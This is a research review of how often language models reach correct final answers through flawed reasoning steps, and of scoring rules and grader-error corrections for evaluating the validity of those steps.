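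### Six kinds of flaw

Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward only for correct final answers. They collected four of its solutions to each of 170 problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and the American competitions AMC and AIME. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a list of flaws, and four doctoral students checked the solutions and refined the list.

| Type | Example | Count |
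|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not 0, but the solution is *x* = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the task asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declares that *n*² + *n* is always even | 21 |
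| Miracle steps | Solves a wrong equation to get *x* = −827, then writes the correct *x* = 73 on the next line | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the task asks for the absolute value | 15 |

One solution can contain several types of flaw. One olympiad problem was to find all pairs of functions on the positive integers that satisfy a given equation. After two failed guesses, the model tried the correct pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without deriving it, and accepted it after checking only the case *n* = 1. In its argument that no other pair works, it also replaced *f*(*f*(*n*)) with *n*², a mistake that did not affect the answer.

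A separate test by the same team gives a rate, which these categories alone don't. People judged 859 solutions with correct final answers and found flaws in 304, or 35%. The solutions came from this model and a second one that the team had trained on marking schemes. The rates in the table come from the published counts.

| Source of problems | Correct final answers | Flawed according to people | Flawed according to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
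|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC | 236 | 45% | 52% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |

The test was meant to show whether Gemini could replace the human judges. Mang and colleagues conclude that it makes "very few spurious accusations", citing a precision of 98.1%, but that figure is the share of Gemini's accepted solutions that people also considered sound. Of the 388 solutions Gemini rejected, people considered 93 (24%) sound. Gemini's verdicts therefore overstate the flawed share, and on MATH they double it. Claude's 26.28% could contain a similar error in either direction.

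The test also bears on whether rewarding final answers encourages flawed reasoning. According to Gemini, training on marking schemes instead of final answers cut miracle steps from 175 to 50, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer, more detailed solutions. The human labels show a much smaller overall change. People found flaws in 38% of correct answers from the model trained on final answers and 33% from the model trained on marking schemes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

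### Memorised answers

A miracle step suggests that the model got the answer from somewhere other than its written work. To test this, Mang and colleagues had the model give only a final answer and used beam search, which keeps the most probable outputs, to list its top 64 candidates. The list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It did so for 83% of problems where the model had produced miracle steps and 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw.

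They conclude that memorisation is probably a significant cause. The model may have seen a problem and its answer during training, and may recall the answer without being able to reconstruct the derivation. They argue that the problems are too hard to solve at a glance, since the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition problems in one attempt even when it shows its working. The answers are also hard to guess, because an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include it only 6.4% of the time.

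An informed guess is much easier, however. The AIME problem whose answer is 809 asks how many of the whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property. The candidates included 1012, 675, 1350, 506 and 1518, which are close to a half, a third, two-thirds, a quarter and three-quarters of 2024. The correct answer is close to two-fifths. The model may have been guessing what share of the numbers qualified instead of recalling the answer.

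The gap between 83% and 63% is also uncertain. The list of flaws contains only 21 miracle-step solutions, so if the test used the same ones, the gap amounts to about four cases. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorisation is only a correlation. A better test would repeat the experiment on problems published after the model's training data was collected, so that a correct answer could not come from memory.

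A model can also reach an answer by computation that it doesn't write down. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines how well models count long lists of items. Of 80 correct answers for lists longer than the model's estimated limit, 30 were given without counting the items. One leading model, with an estimated limit of 132 items, stopped counting at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was correct. A model is unlikely to have memorised the length of a particular list, but it may have estimated the number internally or guessed correctly by chance.

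### Guessable answers

A flawed solution is more likely to reach the correct answer when there are few possible answers. The answer to the coin problem is a small whole number, and a multiple-choice question may have only four or five options.

*ReasoningFlow* offers some evidence of this from reasoning traces. For several models, errors in AIME traces often fed into the final answer, but errors mattered much less on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For example, a model might write down a molecule's structure incorrectly and still choose the right option.

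Guessing cannot explain all of these cases, because a high share of correct final answers on OlympiadBench rest on flawed steps even though the possible answers vary widely and include formulas, intervals and functions. But answers to "find all solutions" problems can be easier to guess than they look. A model can often find the right functions or numbers by trying simple ones, as in the olympiad example. Proving that there are no others is harder, and the final answer doesn't show whether the model did so.

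### Leading models

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading 2025 models on 32 problems chosen to provoke flawed solutions. Their small model had reached the correct answer to each problem at least once in 32 attempts, but always through a flawed solution. Each leading model wrote one solution per problem, and people checked the solutions that reached the correct answer.

| Model | Correct final answers | Flawed | Rate |
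|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42.3% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% |

These rates are much lower than the small model's, which was 100% by design. But the problems are unusual, so the rates do not show how often these models' correct answers rest on flawed steps in general. The rates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 6% to 31% for GPT-5 and 30% to 67% for o4-mini. Mang and colleagues add that o4-mini's solutions were often very short, which made them hard to assess and may have raised its rate.

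Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions from three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model gave one solution per question. They left out multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses less likely. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. The researchers then sorted these errors by their role in the solution.

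| Role of the false step | Solutions | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| In an abandoned attempt, or repaired before the end | 8 | 5.2% |
| In a side remark that the answer does not need | 7 | 4.5% |
| A numerical or algebraic error too small to change the answer | 7 | 4.5% |
| In the argument that supports the answer | 2 | 1.3% |

In one of the two cases in the last row, the question was how a mute changes the sound of a violin, including whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude, a different quantity, decreases. The frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many values in a certain series lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that the values come in identical pairs. The values in the relevant pair differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14,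 so the count was right.

### Harmless slips and strict rules

The physics results suggest that most flawed steps in strong models' correct answers don't affect the conclusion. If only errors in the supporting argument count, the rate falls from 15.6% to 1.3%, although the lower figure is based on two cases and the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 5%. The other errors may still matter, depending on how the solution is used. A student could learn a false fact from a side remark, and an engineer might reuse a wrong intermediate value.

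Long reasoning traces contain even more errors of this kind. In *ReasoningFlow*, about 89% of the errors in DeepSeek-R1's traces on AIME problems played no part in deriving the final answer. Of GPT-OSS's 61 errors, 39 played no part, 20 led to a wrong answer, and only 2 were used in reasoning that still reached the correct answer.

Some of the flaws that Mang and colleagues counted are true claims that the solution doesn't justify. Unchecked preconditions, patterns inferred from a few cases and unproved assumptions account for 73 of the 131 flaws they listed. Yeadon and colleagues' rules would excuse many of these, since under those rules an omitted proof or a plausible unsupported claim is an error only if the claim is false.

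The stricter rule can require more than the problem does. AIME contestants submit only a number, and trusting a pattern after a few cases is a sensible tactic under time pressure. In one of the 32 problems given to the leading models, the corners *D*, *E*, *C* and *F* of two rectangles lie on one line. The annotators faulted all four models for not considering that the points might lie in a different order, though many readers would take the order as given. GPT-5 had only four flawed answers, so counting one disputed case as sound would lower its rate from 13.8% to about 10%.

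Strict grading is more reasonable when the score is meant to show that a model can reason, because a model that divides by *x* without checking for zero will eventually lose a solution. But strictness cannot explain the 43 numerical coincidences and miracle steps, about a third of the list. The written steps in those solutions do not justify the answer, even when they happen to produce it.

### Correct diagnoses with faulty explanations

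*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. The 207 multiple-choice questions came from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each question, GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason to an answer. A physician from the relevant specialty judged each part.

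GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up. But 35.5% of its correct answers had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation:

- 27.2% had a flaw in the description of the image.
- 12.4% had a flaw in the reasoning.
- 8.9% had a flaw in the medical knowledge.

In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease. A doctor who checked only the diagnosis would have no reason to doubt the description, which is a problem if the doctor then uses it for something else, such as judging how far the disease has spread.

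Some of these flaws may be minor, because the physicians could rate a part as "partially correct" if it only missed small details. The physicians may also have missed some flaws. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.917). Less accurate graders may have overlooked errors, though the pattern could also reflect the different questions in each specialty. For most questions, only one physician judged the explanation. On 34 questions with a second judge, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.470 for image descriptions to 0.698 for reasoning.

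The physicians also knew the official answer, which may have made them more forgiving of explanations that ended correctly. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, two physicians looked for false logic in 100 of GPT-4's diagnostic explanations without seeing the question, the correct answer or the grade. This design avoids that possible bias, but a reader who hasn't seen the case cannot notice when an explanation misstates it.

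Results also vary with the type of question. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* reports that GPT-4V gave high-quality explanations on the American medical licensing exam when its answer was correct. The serious problems were mostly on questions with images, which it misread. GPT-4V is now an old model, so neither study shows how often current systems misread a scan. Jin and colleagues also did not grade the physicians' explanations, so it is unknown whether doctors who choose the right answer would do better by the same standard.

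### Comparing the rates

Measured rates differ widely even on the same benchmark. Among OlympiadBench solutions with correct final answers, experts found flawed steps in 32% in ProcessBench, while Mang and colleagues' annotators found them in 53%. The two studies used different models, selections of solutions and grading rules, so the gap does not show that the newer models in the second study reason worse. ProcessBench also excluded solutions on which its experts could not agree, which probably lowered its rate.

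The rules can also contradict each other. Mang and colleagues instruct Gemini to excuse a mistake that the model corrects later but to penalise a missing proof. Yeadon and colleagues count the corrected mistake as an error but excuse the missing proof. The 15.6% in physics would be closer to 10% without the eight errors in abandoned or repaired work, but it would rise by an unknown amount if unsupported claims also counted.

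For models released in 2026, the physics result is the most relevant of these figures, but it covers one subject and only 79 questions. It is a poor estimate for easier work, where most correct answers probably come from sound reasoning, and for problems a model can barely solve. By Ye and colleagues' formula, a better model should have a lower rate on the same questions, and the rate should rise again when researchers replace them with harder ones.

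## Scoring rules that require a correct answer and valid steps

A benchmark can count a flawed correct answer as a success, a failure or something in between. Suppose a garden measures 8 metres by 5. Fencing costs $3 a metre with a minimum charge of $100, and grass seed costs $2 a square metre. The task is to find the total cost of fencing and seeding the garden. A reference solution has six steps:

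1. The perimeter is 26 metres.
2. At $3 a metre, the fencing comes to $78.
3. This is below the minimum, so the fencing costs $100.
4. The area is 40 square metres.
5. The seed costs $80.
6. The total is $180.

Three invented solutions show how the scoring rules differ. Solution A matches the reference. Solution B also has six steps but miscalculates 26 × 3 as 68. Because $68 is below the minimum, B still reaches $180. Solution C correctly calculates the $100 for fencing in three steps, but leaves out the seed and gives $100 as the total in its fourth step.

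### Four ways to score a solution

Answer accuracy gives a solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

Average step accuracy ignores the final answer and looks at the solution's own steps. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Physics*, calculate it for each problem and then average over all problems:

step accuracy = (correct steps) / (steps the model wrote)

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LogiNumSynth*, give partial process credit. A solution gets 1 if its answer is right and its whole chain of reasoning is correct, even if it takes a different route from the reference. Otherwise:

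partial credit = (reference conclusions that the model correctly derived) / (all reference conclusions)

The joint rule is the strictest:

joint score = 1 if the answer is right and every step is valid, otherwise 0

In the table, a step is incorrect if it contains an error or depends on one. In solution B, steps 2, 3 and 6 are incorrect.

| Rule | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
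| Step accuracy | 6/6 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 75% |
| Partial process credit | 1 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 67% |
| Joint rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

The rules rank B and C differently. B scores higher on answer accuracy. C scores higher on step accuracy, which divides by the number of steps the model wrote and so doesn't penalise C for the steps it left out. Partial credit divides by the length of the reference and gives both solutions half marks, while the joint rule fails both.

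Real solutions produce similar reversals. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a model calculated 26,047 where the correct value was 25,913. The last step took the smaller of −69 and a very large number based on this value, so the answer was still −69, as it should have been. The solution got 0.6 for its process. Another model derived five of six conclusions correctly but made an error in the final calculation, so it got 5/6 despite its wrong answer.

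*Sci-ρ* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of fraction by taking the harmonic mean of step precision and step recall. Step precision is the share of the model's steps that are valid, and step recall is the share of the reference steps that the model covers. Solution C has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/6, so it scores 0.60. Solution B scores 0.50.

### Step scores in practice

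*Multi-Physics* contains 1,412 multiple-choice questions from Chinese high-school physics, each with an image. Luo, Yin and colleagues tested 20 models and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge every step. Their answer score gives half a point when a model chooses only some of the correct options.

| Model | Answer score | Average step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 82% |
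| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 48% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was 11 points behind Llama 4 Maverick on answers but 3 points ahead on steps. GPT-4o got nearly half of its steps right but few of its answers, probably because physics solutions often begin with easy steps, such as listing the forces, before the difficult one. A step accuracy of 48% doesn't mean a model can solve about half of the problems. Step accuracy also depends on how finely each model divides its work, and the average number of steps per solution ranged from 3.2 to 7.5.

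Liu and colleagues tested 29 models on problems that a program generates from invented facts and rules. One fact might give Dave a "cold" value of 4, and a rule might use that value to calculate something else. General knowledge doesn't help with these problems. The program records every intermediate conclusion, and these records can serve as the reference for partial credit.

On the harder main problem set, GPT-5 mini got 94.4% of the answers right and scored 79.7% for process. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 72.2% and 13.5%. Deeper chains of rules lowered process scores more than answer accuracy. When the chains grew from at most three levels to between four and six, DeepSeek-R1's answer accuracy stayed at 92.6%, but its process score fell from 91.9% to 76.4%.

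Formatting problems may explain some of these gaps. Each model had to end with a summary listing every fact and rule behind each conclusion, and a second model converted this summary into a form a program could check. On the easiest set, Phi-4-mini-reasoning got 65.2% of the answers right but scored only 4.8% for process. It's hard to believe that nearly all of those right answers came from bad reasoning, so the model may often have failed to write the summary as instructed.

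### The joint rule on olympiad inequalities

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) applies the joint rule to IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 new problems written by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Proofs of inequalities have no final answer to check, so the researchers turned them into two kinds of problem that have one. In the first, the model must find the best constant, such as the largest *C* for which *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) holds for all positive *a* and *b*. In the second, it must determine which relation, such as ≥ or <, holds between two expressions.

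The answers are much easier to find than the proofs. Trying *a* = *b* = 1 in the example suggests that *C* = 2, which is right, but a single case proves nothing about all the others. One model therefore checks the final answer, and four separate judges each look for one type of flaw:

- a general conclusion drawn from particular examples
- a missing or unjustified step
- an approximation, such as 1.414 for √2, that affects the derivation
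- an arithmetic error

A solution counts only if it passes all five checks. The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of right answers that also passed the step judges.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Joint score | Right answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% |
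| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

Grok 3 mini had the highest answer accuracy and the largest drop from that to its joint score, 65.5 points. OpenAI's o3 had the best joint score, although its answer accuracy was below the 43.0% average. It got about as many answers right as GPT-4o, but seven times as many of its solutions had both a correct answer and valid steps. Its lead over o4-mini is less certain, since it was only 11 solutions ahead.

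These results come from runs limited to 10,000 tokens per solution, which probably cut off many attempts by models that reason at length. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7.0% of the answers right under this limit. With more tokens, o3's joint score levelled off at about 31%, while o1's stayed at 8.0%.

Missing justification was the most common flaw. On average, 85.0% of a model's solutions had this flaw, 59.7% generalised from examples, 26.9% relied on approximations and 6.8% contained an arithmetic error.

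Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions. Three of the step judges agreed with the human labels 91% to 96% of the time, but the arithmetic judge agreed only 71% of the time. Its published precision and recall suggest that it usually errs by missing mistakes, so the true joint scores may be lower than reported. The researchers split the task among several judges because a single model checking for everything at once agreed poorly with people.

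### Several attempts at one problem

Researchers often let a model try each problem many times. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate it, they collect *G* attempts, count the number *r* with the right answer, and calculate how likely a random selection of *k* attempts is to include at least one of them:

pass@*k* = 1 − (ways to choose *k* from the *G* − *r* wrong attempts) / (ways to choose *k* from all *G*)

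*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version of Pass@*K* called CoT-Pass@*K* (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). The formula is the same, but *r* counts only attempts with both a correct answer and valid reasoning.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which four have the right answer and only one of those four also has valid steps. For *k* = 5, the ordinary score is 1 − 6/252, or about 98%, and the stricter score is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

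This difference matters in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning on final answers gives a model new reasoning ability. The training makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt, but the pass@*k* of the "base" model, which hasn't had this training, often catches up when it makes enough attempts. Some researchers conclude that the training adds no new reasoning ability and only makes the model more likely to produce good solutions it could already find.

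Wen and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts per problem to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained in this way. The base model caught up with the trained one on pass@*k* and sometimes overtook it, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@*K* for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts. The 2025 problems are the better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended.

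One problem that the base model answered correctly with flawed reasoning concerns a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but still got the answer, 480. Mang and colleagues found a similar gap in their own model, whose verified score on AIME 2024 was 31.2 points below its ordinary pass@1024.

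The result does not settle the dispute, because the trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and disappeared on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve the easier problems or had seen them before, and that training only on math problems with whole-number answers did not transfer to Minerva. The AIME comparison also depends on an 8-billion-parameter judge.

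### Correcting a score for grader error

If researchers know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the overall score. Let *s* be the share of valid solutions that the grader passes, *f* the share of flawed solutions that it passes, and *v* the true share of valid solutions. The grader then passes a share *p* of all solutions:

*p* = *sv* + *f*(1 − *v*), so *v* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

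If the grader passes 95% of valid solutions and 30% of flawed ones, and 82% pass overall, the true share of valid solutions is (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 80%. The correction is small because, out of 100 solutions, the 4 that the grader wrongly rejects nearly offset the 6 that it wrongly accepts.

The grader's errors don't cancel for a weaker model. If only 20% of the model's solutions are valid, the same grader passes 43%. The measured gap between the two models also shrinks, from 60 percentage points to 39.

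For the joint rule, researchers can apply the formula to solutions with correct answers. If a model answers 70% of the problems correctly and 80% of those solutions are valid after correction, its joint score is 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%.

The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because it divides any error in *p* by *s* − *f*. With 200 solutions, the margin of error grows from about 5 to 8 percentage points. The grader's error rates are uncertain too. If the 30% comes from only 50 flawed solutions that people labelled, the true rate could be from about 19% to 44%, which puts the valid share between 75% and 83%. A grader that accepts nearly everything is almost useless for this estimate, because *s* − *f* is close to zero.

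The error rates must also be measured on solutions similar to those being scored. Graders miss more errors on harder problems and in the work of stronger models, so rates measured on school problems would give the wrong correction for olympiad problems. When comparing two models, researchers should ideally have people label a sample of solutions from each.

False acceptances do more damage to pass@*k*, because one is enough to turn a failure into a success. Suppose all ten attempts at a problem reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. If the grader has a 30% chance of accepting each attempt, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one and the model gets credit for the problem is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

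Wen and colleagues had their judge check each solution three times and reported the results under three rules. One rule passed a solution if any check accepted it, another if most did, and the third if all did. The table applies these rules to the invented grader, again assuming its errors are independent.

| Rule | Valid solutions passed | Flawed solutions passed | At least one false acceptance in ten flawed attempts |
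|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95% | 30% | 97% |
| Any of three | over 99% | 66% | over 99% |
| Most of three | 99% | 22% | 91% |
| All three | 86% | 2.7% | 24% |

Requiring all three checks to pass helps most, and wrongly rejecting some valid attempts matters less when a model needs only one success. But even this rule fails with enough attempts. If 100 attempts reach the right answer through flawed steps, the chance of accepting at least one is about 94%. Repeated checks by the same model are also unlikely to be independent.

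This problem probably does not explain Wen and colleagues' main result. The base model seems to produce more correct answers with flawed steps, so false acceptances should raise its score more and narrow the gap. But a judge that consistently rejected the base model's writing style could explain the gap, and repeated checks would not reveal that bias.

A better safeguard for a small benchmark is to have people read the accepted attempts at each problem until they find a valid one. They would often need to read only one or two per problem, even if the model made a thousand attempts.

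### Harmless slips and terse writing

The main objection to the joint rule is that a solution loses all credit for one harmless slip. Longer solutions are more likely to lose credit this way. If each step has an independent 98% chance of being valid, a ten-step solution is fully valid 82% of the time and a thirty-step solution only 55%, so a model could raise its score by writing fewer steps.

Mang and colleagues saw signs of this effect when training on marking schemes produced longer solutions with more harmless errors. Longer solutions were also somewhat less likely to pass verification (correlation −0.24), which the researchers cite as evidence that the model was not gaining marks through length alone. The same correlation would appear if the rule penalised thoroughness, or if harder problems needed longer solutions.

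One remedy is to reject a solution only for errors that the answer depends on. Sheng and colleagues partly do this by allowing approximations in side remarks or as a guide to intuition. Whether graders apply this rule can change a result greatly, as it did for the physics solutions in the previous section. Another remedy is to give partial credit or a mark out of 7, as olympiads do, but the score then no longer measures the share of solutions that a reader can trust.

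Conversely, a terse solution may omit a justification that the model could have given, and the IneqMath judge for missing justification would reject it. Sheng and colleagues asked every model for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps", which fairly answers the complaint that the question required only a constant. But the instruction doesn't specify how much detail is enough, and an expert might accept some of the omissions that the judge rejected. A benchmark could reduce this difficulty by publishing examples of acceptable and unacceptable omissions.

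### Unfamiliar methods

A grader that compares a solution with a reference may also reject a valid method it does not recognise. Liu and colleagues avoid this by checking each step against the facts and rules of the problem. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 got full marks for reaching an answer in two steps when the reference took five. This works because a program can check every step in a solution to their artificial problems. But if such a solution ended in a wrong answer, its partial credit would still depend on how many of the reference conclusions it had derived.

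This objection applies more strongly to the recall measure used by Azmi and colleagues, because a correct shortcut skips some reference steps. Mang and colleagues designed their marking schemes to accept any valid method, but they acknowledge that a grader that stays fixed while the model improves may give too little credit to new, valid reasoning.

Changing the problem sometimes exposes flawed reasoning without any step grading. Azmi and colleagues wrote 606 science and mathematics problems as templates, generated ten versions of each with different numbers or images, and counted a template as solved only if the model answered every version correctly. In mathematics, GPT-5.4 answered 90.3% of individual versions correctly but solved only 72.4% of the templates. The multiplication slip in solution B would lead to a wrong answer if it recurred in a version with a larger garden, where the fencing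 cost more than the minimum charge.

This approach accepts any method and writing style, but it penalises occasional slips. A model with an independent 99% chance of success on each version would solve only about 90% of the templates.

### Dependence on one judge

All these step scores rely on language models, and some of the models used as judges were also being evaluated. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every step in *Multi-Physics* and came second in the resulting ranking. GPT-5.4 was the only judge in *Sci-ρ* and had the best step scores. Both models also did very well on answers, which did not depend on their judgement of the steps, so these results don't prove that they were biased towards their own solutions. But a model that misses a mistake when writing a solution may also miss it when grading.

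Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people. Wen and colleagues manually checked some of their judge's verdicts on the hardest problems, where the base model had reached right answers through flawed reasoning. This can confirm that the judge finds real errors, but without a random sample it can't give the error rates needed to correct for the judge's mistakes. Mang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.90 for their judge and found no evidence that it favored the model they had trained, but they acknowledge that using a language model as the judge introduces noise.

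A second judge from another developer would be a stronger check. If both judges rank the models in the same order, the ranking is less likely to reflect one judge's biases. The scores could still be too high or too low, so researchers would need human labels to correct them.

### Matching the rule to the claim

No single rule suits every claim about a model.

| Claim | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| The model usually gets the right answer to this kind of question | Answer accuracy |
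| The model's steps are less reliable in one topic than in another | Average step accuracy, with steps of similar size |
| One model gets further than another on problems that neither can finish | Partial process credit |
| A reader can rely on the model's written solutions | Joint score, corrected for grader error |
| The model can find a sound solution if it has many attempts | Pass@*k* with verified reasoning |

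Answer accuracy is enough for someone who needs only the final answer and can check it another way. A tutoring service needs the joint score because its students will read the steps. Publishing both scores takes little extra work once the grading is done, and dividing the joint score by answer accuracy gives the share of correct answers whose steps were also judged valid.

Pass@*k* describes what a model can produce in *k* attempts, which may be more than a user can benefit from. A mathematician may be happy to receive one valid proof among a hundred attempts because they can recognise it, but a student has no reliable way to find it. The joint score for a single attempt is therefore a better guide to what the student will get.
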